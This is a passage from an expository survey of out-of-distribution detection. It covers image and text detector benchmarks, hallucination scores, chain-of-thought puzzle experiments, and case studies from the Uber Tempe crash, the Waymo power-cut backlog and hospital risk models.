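The gap between the two protocols depends largely on whether the detector can tell which known classes an input resembles. If the OOD images in one collection are mostly plants, a detector can learn that anything close to "daisy" is OOD, which does not help it detect striped fabric. Lee and Kang tested this by giving a linear detector the distances from an input to every class mean, either in a fixed order, so the detector could tell which class each distance belonged to, or sorted by size, which hid the classes. On ImageNet the gap was 8.3 points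 with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8 points. The gap was larger with the fixed order on all 17 networks.

This is good evidence about the cause, because both versions used the same numbers and fitting method. Class information may still be useful, since on ImageNet the version with the fixed order did slightly better on held-out collections, 90.1% against 88.9%. The size of the detector mattered much less. When Lee and Kang increased a detector's parameters from 13 to about 540,000 without changing its inputs, the gap grew by only 1.6 points.

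Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation collection was the only kind of tuning that passed the held-out check. The constant sets how much weight a score gives to the variation in an input's distances from the class means. The tuned score's reported AUROC was almost identical to its held-out AUROC on both benchmarks, but it was also within 0.3 points of VarRatio, which has no constant to tune. The check is also imperfect, because the validation collections, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are among the test collections. OpenOOD requires validation and test classes to differ, but a detector can still learn what the two parts of one collection have in common.

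Lee and Kang's study covers two image benchmarks and a few ways of fitting detectors. The gap was still shrinking as they added OOD collections for fitting, so a much more varied set might narrow it further. Their result also affects how we should read the earlier experiments with linear oracles. Li and colleagues trained their oracle on images from the collections they tested it on, so some of its advantage over ordinary detectors may come from recognising the collection.

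### How many flags are right

In the earlier conformal example, most flags were false alarms because OOD inputs were rare. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many OOD inputs the detector catches. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%, about the best near-OOD figure for ImageNet in Lee and Kang's comparison. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. It also flags 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and misses the other 60. Of the 535 flags, 40 are correct, or about 7%.

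| OOD share of 10,000 inputs | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 495 | 40 | 7% |
| 10% | 450 | 400 | 47% |
| 50% | 250 | 2,000 | 89% |

The last row is close to the mix in a benchmark that has 45,000 ImageNet test images and 49,000 images from SSB-hard. A detector can therefore be right about nearly all the inputs it flags on the benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in use. OpenOOD also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the mix, unlike AUROC and FPR95, but the reported figure is for the benchmark's mix, not a particular system's.

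A better score would be of limited help. With 1% OOD inputs, a detector that caught all 100 of them at the same threshold would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer OOD inputs. If the scores of ID and OOD inputs follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% would catch about 17 of the 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 4 at 0.1%. Even at the 0.1% rate, only around 30% of its flags would be right.

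Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of error is. Checking 535 cases by hand to find 40 unfamiliar ones may be worthwhile for medical scans but not for sorting holiday photographs.

### Novelty or errors

These calculations count a flag as right when the input is OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target for a *runtime monitor*, a component that discards unsafe predictions while a system is in use. They would judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, and they call inputs the model gets wrong *out-of-model-scope*. In experiments on popular datasets, they found that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that catches errors best.

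In the example above, suppose the classifier labels 90% of the 9,900 ID inputs correctly and the 100 OOD inputs belong to new classes. It makes 990 errors on ID inputs and 100 on OOD ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 OOD errors, about 9% of the total. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the classifier's errors as the detection target and notes that even the training set often contains examples the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors, since a model can also succeed on OOD inputs.

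The error-based target also has drawbacks. Retraining the classifier changes which inputs are out of scope, so the monitor needs a new evaluation. A lucky guess on a strange input counts as a success, although the classifier may get the next similar input wrong. Operators may also want to know about novel inputs whether or not the classifier gets them right, for instance because a camera has failed or because they need to collect new training data.

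In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) propose a target between the two, which is to detect shifts that affect the deployed model. Their score combines an estimate of how the training density changes around an input with the model's sensitivity to each part of that input. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂ and its training inputs follow a standard normal distribution. If both inputs rise by 1, neither the output nor the average score changes. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, the output rises by 2 and the average score changes by 2. In a simulation of this kind, the score and the prediction error were both largest when the shift was in the sensitive direction, while a density-based score hardly varied with direction.

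However, a model can fail to respond to a change that should affect its output. In the earlier example where x₂ was always zero in training, weight decay brought the weight on x₂ to zero. If the correct output does depend on x₂, a shift in x₂ causes errors, but neither the model nor this score responds to the shift.

The earlier disagreement about covariate shift also affects how researchers score detectors. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift as well as new classes, because a change of style or image quality can make a model's output unpredictable. In OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* tests, Zhang and colleagues add images with covariate shift to the ID test set, so a detector loses points for rejecting them. If the cat-and-dog classifier received a blurry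 photo of a cat, a detector that flagged it would be right by the first standard but would lose points under the second.

| Input | Classifier's label | New classes only | Any change of distribution | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPerm (a rare cat) | Dog | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred dog, new camera | Dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog, new camera | Cat | Accept | Flag | Flag |
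| Aeroplane | Cat | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The aeroplane is the only example that gets the same label under all three targets. Existing detectors do worse when they have to accept images with covariate shift. When Noda and colleagues added covariate shift to their ImageNet test, the AUROC of all nine CLIP detectors fell by about 4 to 7 points, although their ranking hardly changed. Mondal and colleagues count blur as OOD, while Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, so a detector that flags every blurred dog does well on the first test and badly on the second. We therefore cannot compare scores from the two kinds of test.

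## Experiments on language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and selecting a token. It accepts any text as input, so deciding which inputs are out-of-distribution is harder than it is for a classifier of cats and dogs.

### Which distribution counts as the training distribution

Almost every fairly long prompt is new in the sense that its exact sequence of tokens does not appear in the training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens can contain at most ten trillion of them. Most new prompts recombine familiar words and ideas, so how novel they are depends on which combinations we treat as different, as it did for the Good–Turing estimate.

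*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists further obstacles. Developers often keep their training data secret, the data are so broad that it is hard to find text outside them, and training runs in several phases. A typical chatbot first learns to predict text from the web, then trains on example conversations. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, it generates answers and a reward determines which kinds become more likely. The training text in this phase comes from the model itself and changes as the model does. A request for a bread recipe might resemble thousands of web pages but none of the example conversations, so whether it is in-distribution depends on which phase's data it is compared with.

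Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing a different reference distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) defines in-distribution text as text within the domain a service provider has chosen. For a bank's assistant, the bread recipe is then OOD, although the underlying model could probably answer it well. *Trust The Typical* uses about 40,000 safe prompts as its reference. Both definitions are practical, but neither identifies prompts beyond what the model learned in training.

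### Training a model on known data

Researchers can know the training distribution exactly if they create the data and train a model from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their puzzles apply two operations in turn to a short string of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction rotate–shift, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

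Zhao and colleagues found that the models solved every puzzle when the test used the same pairs of operations as training, but none when one or both operations were missing from training. They also tested new pairings of operations that the models had practised separately.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
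| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model rotated APPL correctly to NCCY but then shifted it instead of rotating it again. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were coincidences. Rotating and shifting give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, such as ANAN, or about 0.006%. In the last two rows, the answers were right only because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. The models copied the order they had learned, so their written steps did not match the instructions.

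The design partly explains why the failure was so complete. In the first row's training data, a shift followed every initial rotation, so a model could ignore the second instruction after a rotation and still solve every training puzzle. The data are consistent with both ignoring that instruction and following it, just as data in which x₂ was always zero were consistent with any weight on x₂.

Accuracy was a little higher in tests that used string reversal instead of rotation. A model trained on the other three pairs of shift and reverse answered 9.2% of reverse–reverse puzzles correctly. Shifting a four-letter string gives the same result as reversing it whenever the second and fourth letters match, which happens for one string in 26. This coincidence would account for about 4 of the 9 percentage points, and some of the rest may be real generalisation.

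Changing the length hurt performance just as much. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the four they were trained on. Performance on new lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues joined the training texts and cut them into segments, which exposed the model to more varied lengths. Padding each text with blanks to a fixed length did not help.

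To support the experiments, Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, a model's expected test loss is at most its training loss plus twice the *total variation distance* between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. If half the test puzzles are of a kind absent from training, the distance is 0.5 and the bound is at least 1, which allows any error rate. An upper bound on error also cannot show that a model will fail, so the case for brittleness depends on the experiments.

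### When models recover or generalise

Very few new examples were needed to repair the failures on new pairs. Zhao and colleagues *fine-tuned* their models, or trained them further, on data that included some examples of the missing pair. Accuracy rose quickly when these made up about 0.015% of the data, or 15 examples in 100,000. They call this a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But so few examples cannot cover most four-letter strings, so the model must have applied the new pair to strings it had never seen with that pair. The model could already do much of the task, and the added examples removed the ambiguity about the second instruction.

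Models generalised less well to new strings. A model trained on the letters A to M kept writing those letters when the puzzle used only N to Z. Fine-tuning on new strings helped mainly when they closely resembled the test strings.

Other researchers have trained models that handle longer problems than their training data contain. Zhao and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2024), who got models to generalise well in arithmetic by building the task's structure into the way the models represent each token's position. They also cite two 2025 studies in which chain-of-thought reasoning partly improved generalisation on multi-step tasks. These results fit the earlier finding that networks extrapolate well when their architecture matches the function they must learn.

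### What small models can show about large ones

The smallest models in the puzzle experiments had about 62,000 parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than any deployed chatbot. In a blog post about the study, Sean Goedecke objects that the model is "just too small" to reason. He also argues that the puzzles test computation instead of reasoning, because they give a model no choice of approach and no chance to notice a mistake and try something else. Reasoning models often notice mistakes and change approach, typically after writing a word such as "wait".

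The objection about size is the weaker of the two, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both solved every familiar puzzle, but Llama solved 8.52% of puzzles with new pairs of operations and Qwen solved 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles, neither model solved any one-step puzzles. Llama also solved no three-step puzzles, and Qwen solved 0.26% of them.

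However, these results do not show how well Llama or Qwen would apply two operations described in ordinary English. Before fine-tuning, their answers to the puzzles were random. Fine-tuning used 24,000 batches of 128 examples, or about three million examples of a very narrow task. That much repetition may have taught the models a fixed routine they would not otherwise have followed. Goedecke's objection about backtracking also applies to models of any size, because the puzzles never require backtracking.

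The experiments show that a model can write fluent intermediate steps without having learned a general procedure. Because Zhao and colleagues controlled the training data, they could also attribute the failures to specific omissions from it. A developer who finds a similar failure in a deployed model usually can't check whether the relevant combination was in its training data.

The failure rates on these puzzles do not apply to deployed models, because ordinary text contains far more operations and pairings, many of which contradict a shortcut such as "always shift after rotating". CLIP's success with new combinations of familiar objects suggests that varied data can help, although CLIP is an image model and did worse on unusual pairings. A more informative experiment would use the same puzzles with more operations and test whether accuracy rises on pairs missing from the training data.

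### Likelihood, length and stock phrases

The simplest OOD score for text is the probability that a language model gives to it. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token text has a probability of about 0.001 and a 100-token text about 10^-30, although neither contains anything more surprising than the other. Researchers therefore usually average over the tokens. For a text y of T tokens written in response to an input x, the *perplexity* is

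exp(−(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]).

Both example texts have a perplexity of 2. A higher perplexity means a more surprising text, but because perplexity averages over all tokens, a strange word can be hard to detect in a long text. If one token has a probability of 0.0001 and all the others 0.5, the perplexity is about 11 for a 5-token text but only 2.2 for a 100-token text.

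Common phrases also distort likelihood, much as plain backgrounds do in images. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". Such a stock sentence can have low perplexity even though the model has failed on an unfamiliar input.

A likelihood ratio reduces the effect of common phrasing in the input. Shaheen and Mendelson use one as their main baseline, comparing a general language model with a copy fine-tuned on the chosen domain:

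log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_general(x).

Suppose a bank's fine-tuned model assigns a log-probability of −32 to a question about a blocked card and −28 to a question about boiling an egg, because the egg question uses more common wording. The general model assigns them −45 and −22. The egg question looks more familiar when judged by the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, but the log of the ratio between the two models' likelihoods is 13 for the card question and −6 for the egg question. *Trust The Typical* criticises this method for the computation needed to run two models and for assuming that the general model covers all OOD text.

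### Distances between hidden states

A language model also computes a list of features, called a *hidden state* or token embedding, for each token. Earlier researchers averaged these lists into one to apply the Mahalanobis distance to a whole text. Averaging loses information about individual tokens, as Hofmann, Huber and colleagues show with two-token texts that have two features per token. In the familiar texts, one token's features are near (1, 1) and the other's are near (−1, −1). In the unfamiliar texts, they are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is close to (0, 0) for both groups, so no distance between averages can separate them.

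The AP-OOD detector replaces the plain average of token features with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, a token with features z has a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how much more weight goes to tokens that point in that direction. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text have w·z equal to 2 and −2 and weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have w·z equal to 0, so their weighted average is 0. The detector can therefore tell the two texts apart, whereas the plain average of w·z is 0 for both.

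AP-OOD computes the same quantity over the whole training collection and sums the squared differences across many directions:

d² = Σⱼ (text's average along wⱼ − training average along wⱼ)².

In the example, d² is about 0 for familiar texts and 3.7 for unfamiliar texts. Training finds directions that make d² small for familiar texts, and a term that rewards longer vectors keeps them from all shrinking to zero. When β is 0, every token has the same weight. If there are also as many directions as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

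Hofmann, Huber and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles. The table gives AUROC. Perplexity uses the generated summary, and the other scores use the hidden states of the input. Deep SVDD, an earlier method, learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
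|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41.7% | 52.9% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.0% | 86.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 75.8% | 91.4% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| AP-OOD | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The gain was largest on news from other publishers, the texts most like the training data. Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. With the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.67% of the unfamiliar texts, compared with 27.84% for Deep SVDD.

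Detection was much harder in translation from English to French. The best version of AP-OOD still accepted 70.37% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77.08% for perplexity. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues explain that perplexity was more competitive here because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. Uncertainty is therefore a better sign of an unfamiliar input in translation than in summarization, where uncertainty may be high even for a familiar article because many different summaries would be acceptable.

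Detection improved further when AP-OOD also trained on outlier texts, but the detector then depends on which outliers were chosen. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues acknowledge that most of the plausible OOD inputs remain untested. They tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small general language model, but applying it to large ones is still difficult because their training data is secret and they are trained in several phases.

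Shaheen and Mendelson avoid these problems by learning only from examples of the chosen domain. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their detector records which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer and flags texts with improbable sequences. In a preliminary test on 12 pairs of datasets, checking features separately gave an average AUROC of 84.5%, while checking pairs from neighbouring layers gave 91.6%. The full detector did much worse with a 2-billion-parameter model on CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 specific purposes. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features were too coarse to distinguish these purposes.

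*Trust The Typical* applies OOD detection to harmful text. In one test with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for ordinary distance from the mean. The full detector compares each text with its nearest safe neighbours. When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval collection, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. However, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, so the detector may have partly learned to tell tweets from instructions. Lee and Kang found the same problem with image collections. A harmful request written in the style of an ordinary instruction would be a harder test.

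### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply OOD scores to the detection of false answers. They count any incorrect response as a hallucination and treat each choice of token as a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far the features z are from a point where the model would prefer another token. If a is the most likely token and c an alternative, the distance is approximately

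|(w_a − w_c)·z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖,

where w and b are the weights and constant that produce each token's logit. The numerator is the difference between the two logits. If the logits differ by 3 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. The detector divides this by the distance from z to the mean of the training features, then averages over alternative tokens and over the whole response. A low average suggests a wrong answer.

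To adapt the score, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace the training mean, which is unavailable, with the point where the logits vary least. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose final layer has no constants, this point is the origin. They also limit the comparison to the most likely alternatives, since the distances to irrelevant tokens add noise. Their second score, NCI, measures how closely the features align with the weights of the most likely token. For this Llama model, NCI equals the largest logit divided by the length of z.

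The table gives AUROC, here the probability that a random correct response has a higher score than a random incorrect one.

| Model and score | Common sense (CSQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NCI | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity | 61.9% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
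| Qwen-2.5-7B, NCI | 71.6% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fDBD | 72.5% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

Both scores beat perplexity throughout and need almost no extra computation, but they still put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. The AQuA test has only 254 questions, so small differences there are uncertain. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested only these two OOD scores and note that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often a few tokens long.

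A language model's output can be uncertain both when the input is unfamiliar and when the answer is false, so a score that measures uncertainty can help detect either. The two problems are nearly the same for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied.

A language model will not necessarily get an unfamiliar question wrong, because it can write out almost any answer. For example, it may correctly add two long numbers that never appeared together in its training data. In this respect, many unfamiliar prompts are closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

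Models can also be wrong about familiar topics. A false belief that many web pages repeat is part of the training distribution, and a model may state it confidently. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. NCI had an AUROC of 68.2% and perplexity 63.8%, so both scores predicted errors somewhat better than chance. But none of these experiments separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, so they do not show that false answers come from OOD inputs.

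Detecting OOD prompts also differs from detecting wrong answers because a model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. An OOD score computed from the prompt alone would be the same both times, so a system could not use it to decide which answer to withhold.

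## Observations of deployed systems

After a deployed system fails, investigators can often use logs to reconstruct what it did. Showing that the input was unlike the training data is harder, because they also need to know what that data contained.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the car's software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

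| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
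| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also assigned no direction of travel to anything it classified as "other", so it treated those objects as stationary. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

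The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking at her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

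At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres (243 feet) away and had enough room to stop. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 42 metres to stop.

The NTSB established the sequence of classifications, the discarded positions and the missing provision for jaywalking. The changing labels are consistent with training data that contained few people pushing bicycles across roads at night, but also with poor sensor readings or a classifier that handled such people badly despite having many examples. The software classified the woman as an unknown object 0.4 seconds after first detecting her and then assumed that the object would stay still, so a missing OOD detector was not the main problem.

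Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This is weak evidence about how the software would respond to other unfamiliar objects, since the engineers already knew which case it had to handle.

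### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, gave its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came so close together that they created a backlog, and vehicles waiting for answers added to the congestion.

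As a result, people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. At a city hearing in March 2026, an emergency official said that a staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

A backlog of this kind can form even if there are enough staff for an ordinary day. Two months after the power cut, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That may be enough when requests are spread out, but if 800 vehicles requested help at once and each request took one minute to answer, the last vehicle would wait about 11 minutes. A power cut changes the inputs of every vehicle in an area at the same time, so the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the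 number of assistants needed.

Waymo's account establishes that the requests piled up, but not that dark signals were rare in the training data or that the vehicles could not recognise them. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, so a vehicle might send one because of a cautious rule and not because the scene was unfamiliar. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the vehicles' software did not appear to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure".

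### Failures without a count of successes

Neither case shows how often vehicles fail in unfamiliar situations, because that rate also depends on how many such situations they handled correctly. Suppose one fleet meets ten people pushing bicycles across a road and hits one, while another meets 100,000 and hits one. The two crash reports could be identical, although the first fleet's failure rate is 10,000 times higher. Investigators who start from a crash have no reason to record the other encounters.

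The San Francisco case comes closer, because Waymo published a count of dark signals crossed. Its data also showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But dividing one figure by the other would not give a failure rate, because the two counts may cover different hours and a vehicle can stop for reasons unrelated to a dark signal. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said that only an expert review of each stop could determine for certain whether the vehicle had needed the remote help it received.

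SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the zone between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure therefore seems to count stops, including repeat stops by the same vehicle.

Companies hold much of the missing information. In January 2026, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described a regulatory conference at which Waymo's representative would say only that stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". A US senator later asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about remote assistance. None disclosed how often its assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The intervention rate would still be incomplete evidence, because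 it leaves out unfamiliar situations in which the vehicle should have requested assistance but didn't.

### Risk models at new hospitals

Hospitals can measure failure rates more easily because they usually learn what happened to each patient. An early example of poor performance was the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* summarises a test at a large academic centre, where the model had an AUROC of 63% for telling patients with sepsis from those without it. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

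Those figures describe the original version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the updated version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 82% and 92%. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false.

A model may perform poorly at a new hospital for reasons other than a difference between the patients there and those in its training data. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the causes. They studied 44,837 intensive-care patients at three Dutch hospitals that already use a model to help decide when patients can leave intensive care. One of the hospitals, Maasstad, does no cardiac surgery, so its training data have a known gap. They trained a model on each hospital's records to predict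 whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. The table gives AUROC for the two hospitals that perform cardiac surgery, OLVG and Amsterdam University Medical Center (AUMC).

| Hospital that supplied the training data | OLVG, cardiac surgery | OLVG, other patients | AUMC, cardiac surgery | AUMC, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 64.1% | 68.5% | 70.9% | 66.9% |
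| OLVG | 71.6% | 69.5% | 75.6% | 66.1% |
| AUMC | 65.9% | 66.4% | 77.3% | 68.1% |

Maasstad's model scored 6 to 8 points lower than each hospital's own model on cardiac patients, but only about 1 point lower on the others. We would expect this if the gap in its training data mattered. But AUMC's model also lost 5.7 points on OLVG's cardiac patients, although about half of AUMC's own patients had undergone cardiac surgery. Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and local discharge rules may explain this loss.

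The predicted risks were less reliable than the rankings. Only 2.2% of AUMC's cardiac patients returned to intensive care or died within seven days, but OLVG's model predicted 8.5% on average. OLVG's training data included thousands of cardiac patients, so a simple shortage of examples cannot explain the error. If a hospital's discharge rules change the risk for otherwise identical patients, P(Y|X) changes, and no OOD score that uses only the patient's data can detect that.

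Dam and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it, and used the reconstruction error as an OOD score. All the models did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest scores. Across the rest of the range, the performance of the models from other hospitals changed little with the score, so the score was useful mainly for identifying extreme cases.

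### Detectors on clinical data

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on a model that was already in use at a US cancer centre to outline the liver in CT scans. They used one scan per patient, from 400 patients in the centre's own database and 100 in an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. Three medical readers judged each outline, and it counted as a failure if a majority said it needed major editing. Thirteen of the centre's outlines and five of the external ones were failures.

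The aim was therefore to detect the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, rather than unfamiliar scans as such. The best detector, Pairwise Surface DSC, compares outlines from five versions of the network by measuring how much of their surfaces lie within 2 millimetres of each other, and treats low agreement as a sign of failure. Pairwise DSC instead compares the volumes inside the outlines.

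| Detector | Centre's failures caught, of 13 | False alarms | External failures caught, of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 20% | 2 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 | 15% | 0 | 40% |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 37% | 5 | 46% |
| Pairwise DSC | 11 | 23% | 5 | 24% |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 | 12% | 5 | 23% |

Pairwise Surface DSC detected all 18 failures, but a detector that misses 15% of failures would still detect 18 in a row about 5% of the time. The published 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, 100% to 100%, is misleading. Bennett and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling their results, which contained no misses, so none of the resamples could contain one.

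The false-alarm rate is better established, because it is based on 482 successful outlines. It nearly doubled on the external scans, although the threshold stayed the same. Bennett and colleagues had set that threshold using another 400 scans that a radiologist had labelled by hand, 52 of them as failures. They warn that updating the model may require repeating this work. Many failures involved enlarged liver lobes, cysts or tumours. Such livers may have been rare among the model's 2,840 training scans, but the study did not test that explanation.

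Other recent clinical results look better, partly because the task is different. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 96.0% for detecting microscope slides outside a lung-cancer model's scope. With the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, the detector found 91.9% of the OOD slides. These slides came from cancers of other organs and, according to a preprint of the same work, numbered 698 from 631 patients. The researchers assembled the mixture of slides, and the share of correct flags would fall in a laboratory that seldom receives slides from other organs.

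*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) tested an out-of-distribution detector for a tumour classifier that uses chemical marks on DNA. On 33 samples collected during clinical work, the detector had a false-positive rate of 6.5% when set to a 95% detection rate. Using clinical samples instead of a constructed test set is a strength, but each sample is 3% of the total, so one or two unusual ones could change the result noticeably.

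### Domains of validity stated in advance

Some fields expect developers to state which inputs a model covers before anyone uses it. Models that predict chemical toxicity do so from *descriptors*, numbers that summarise a molecule's structure or properties. Under the OECD's 2004 principles for validating such models, developers should define an *applicability domain*, the region of inputs the model covers.

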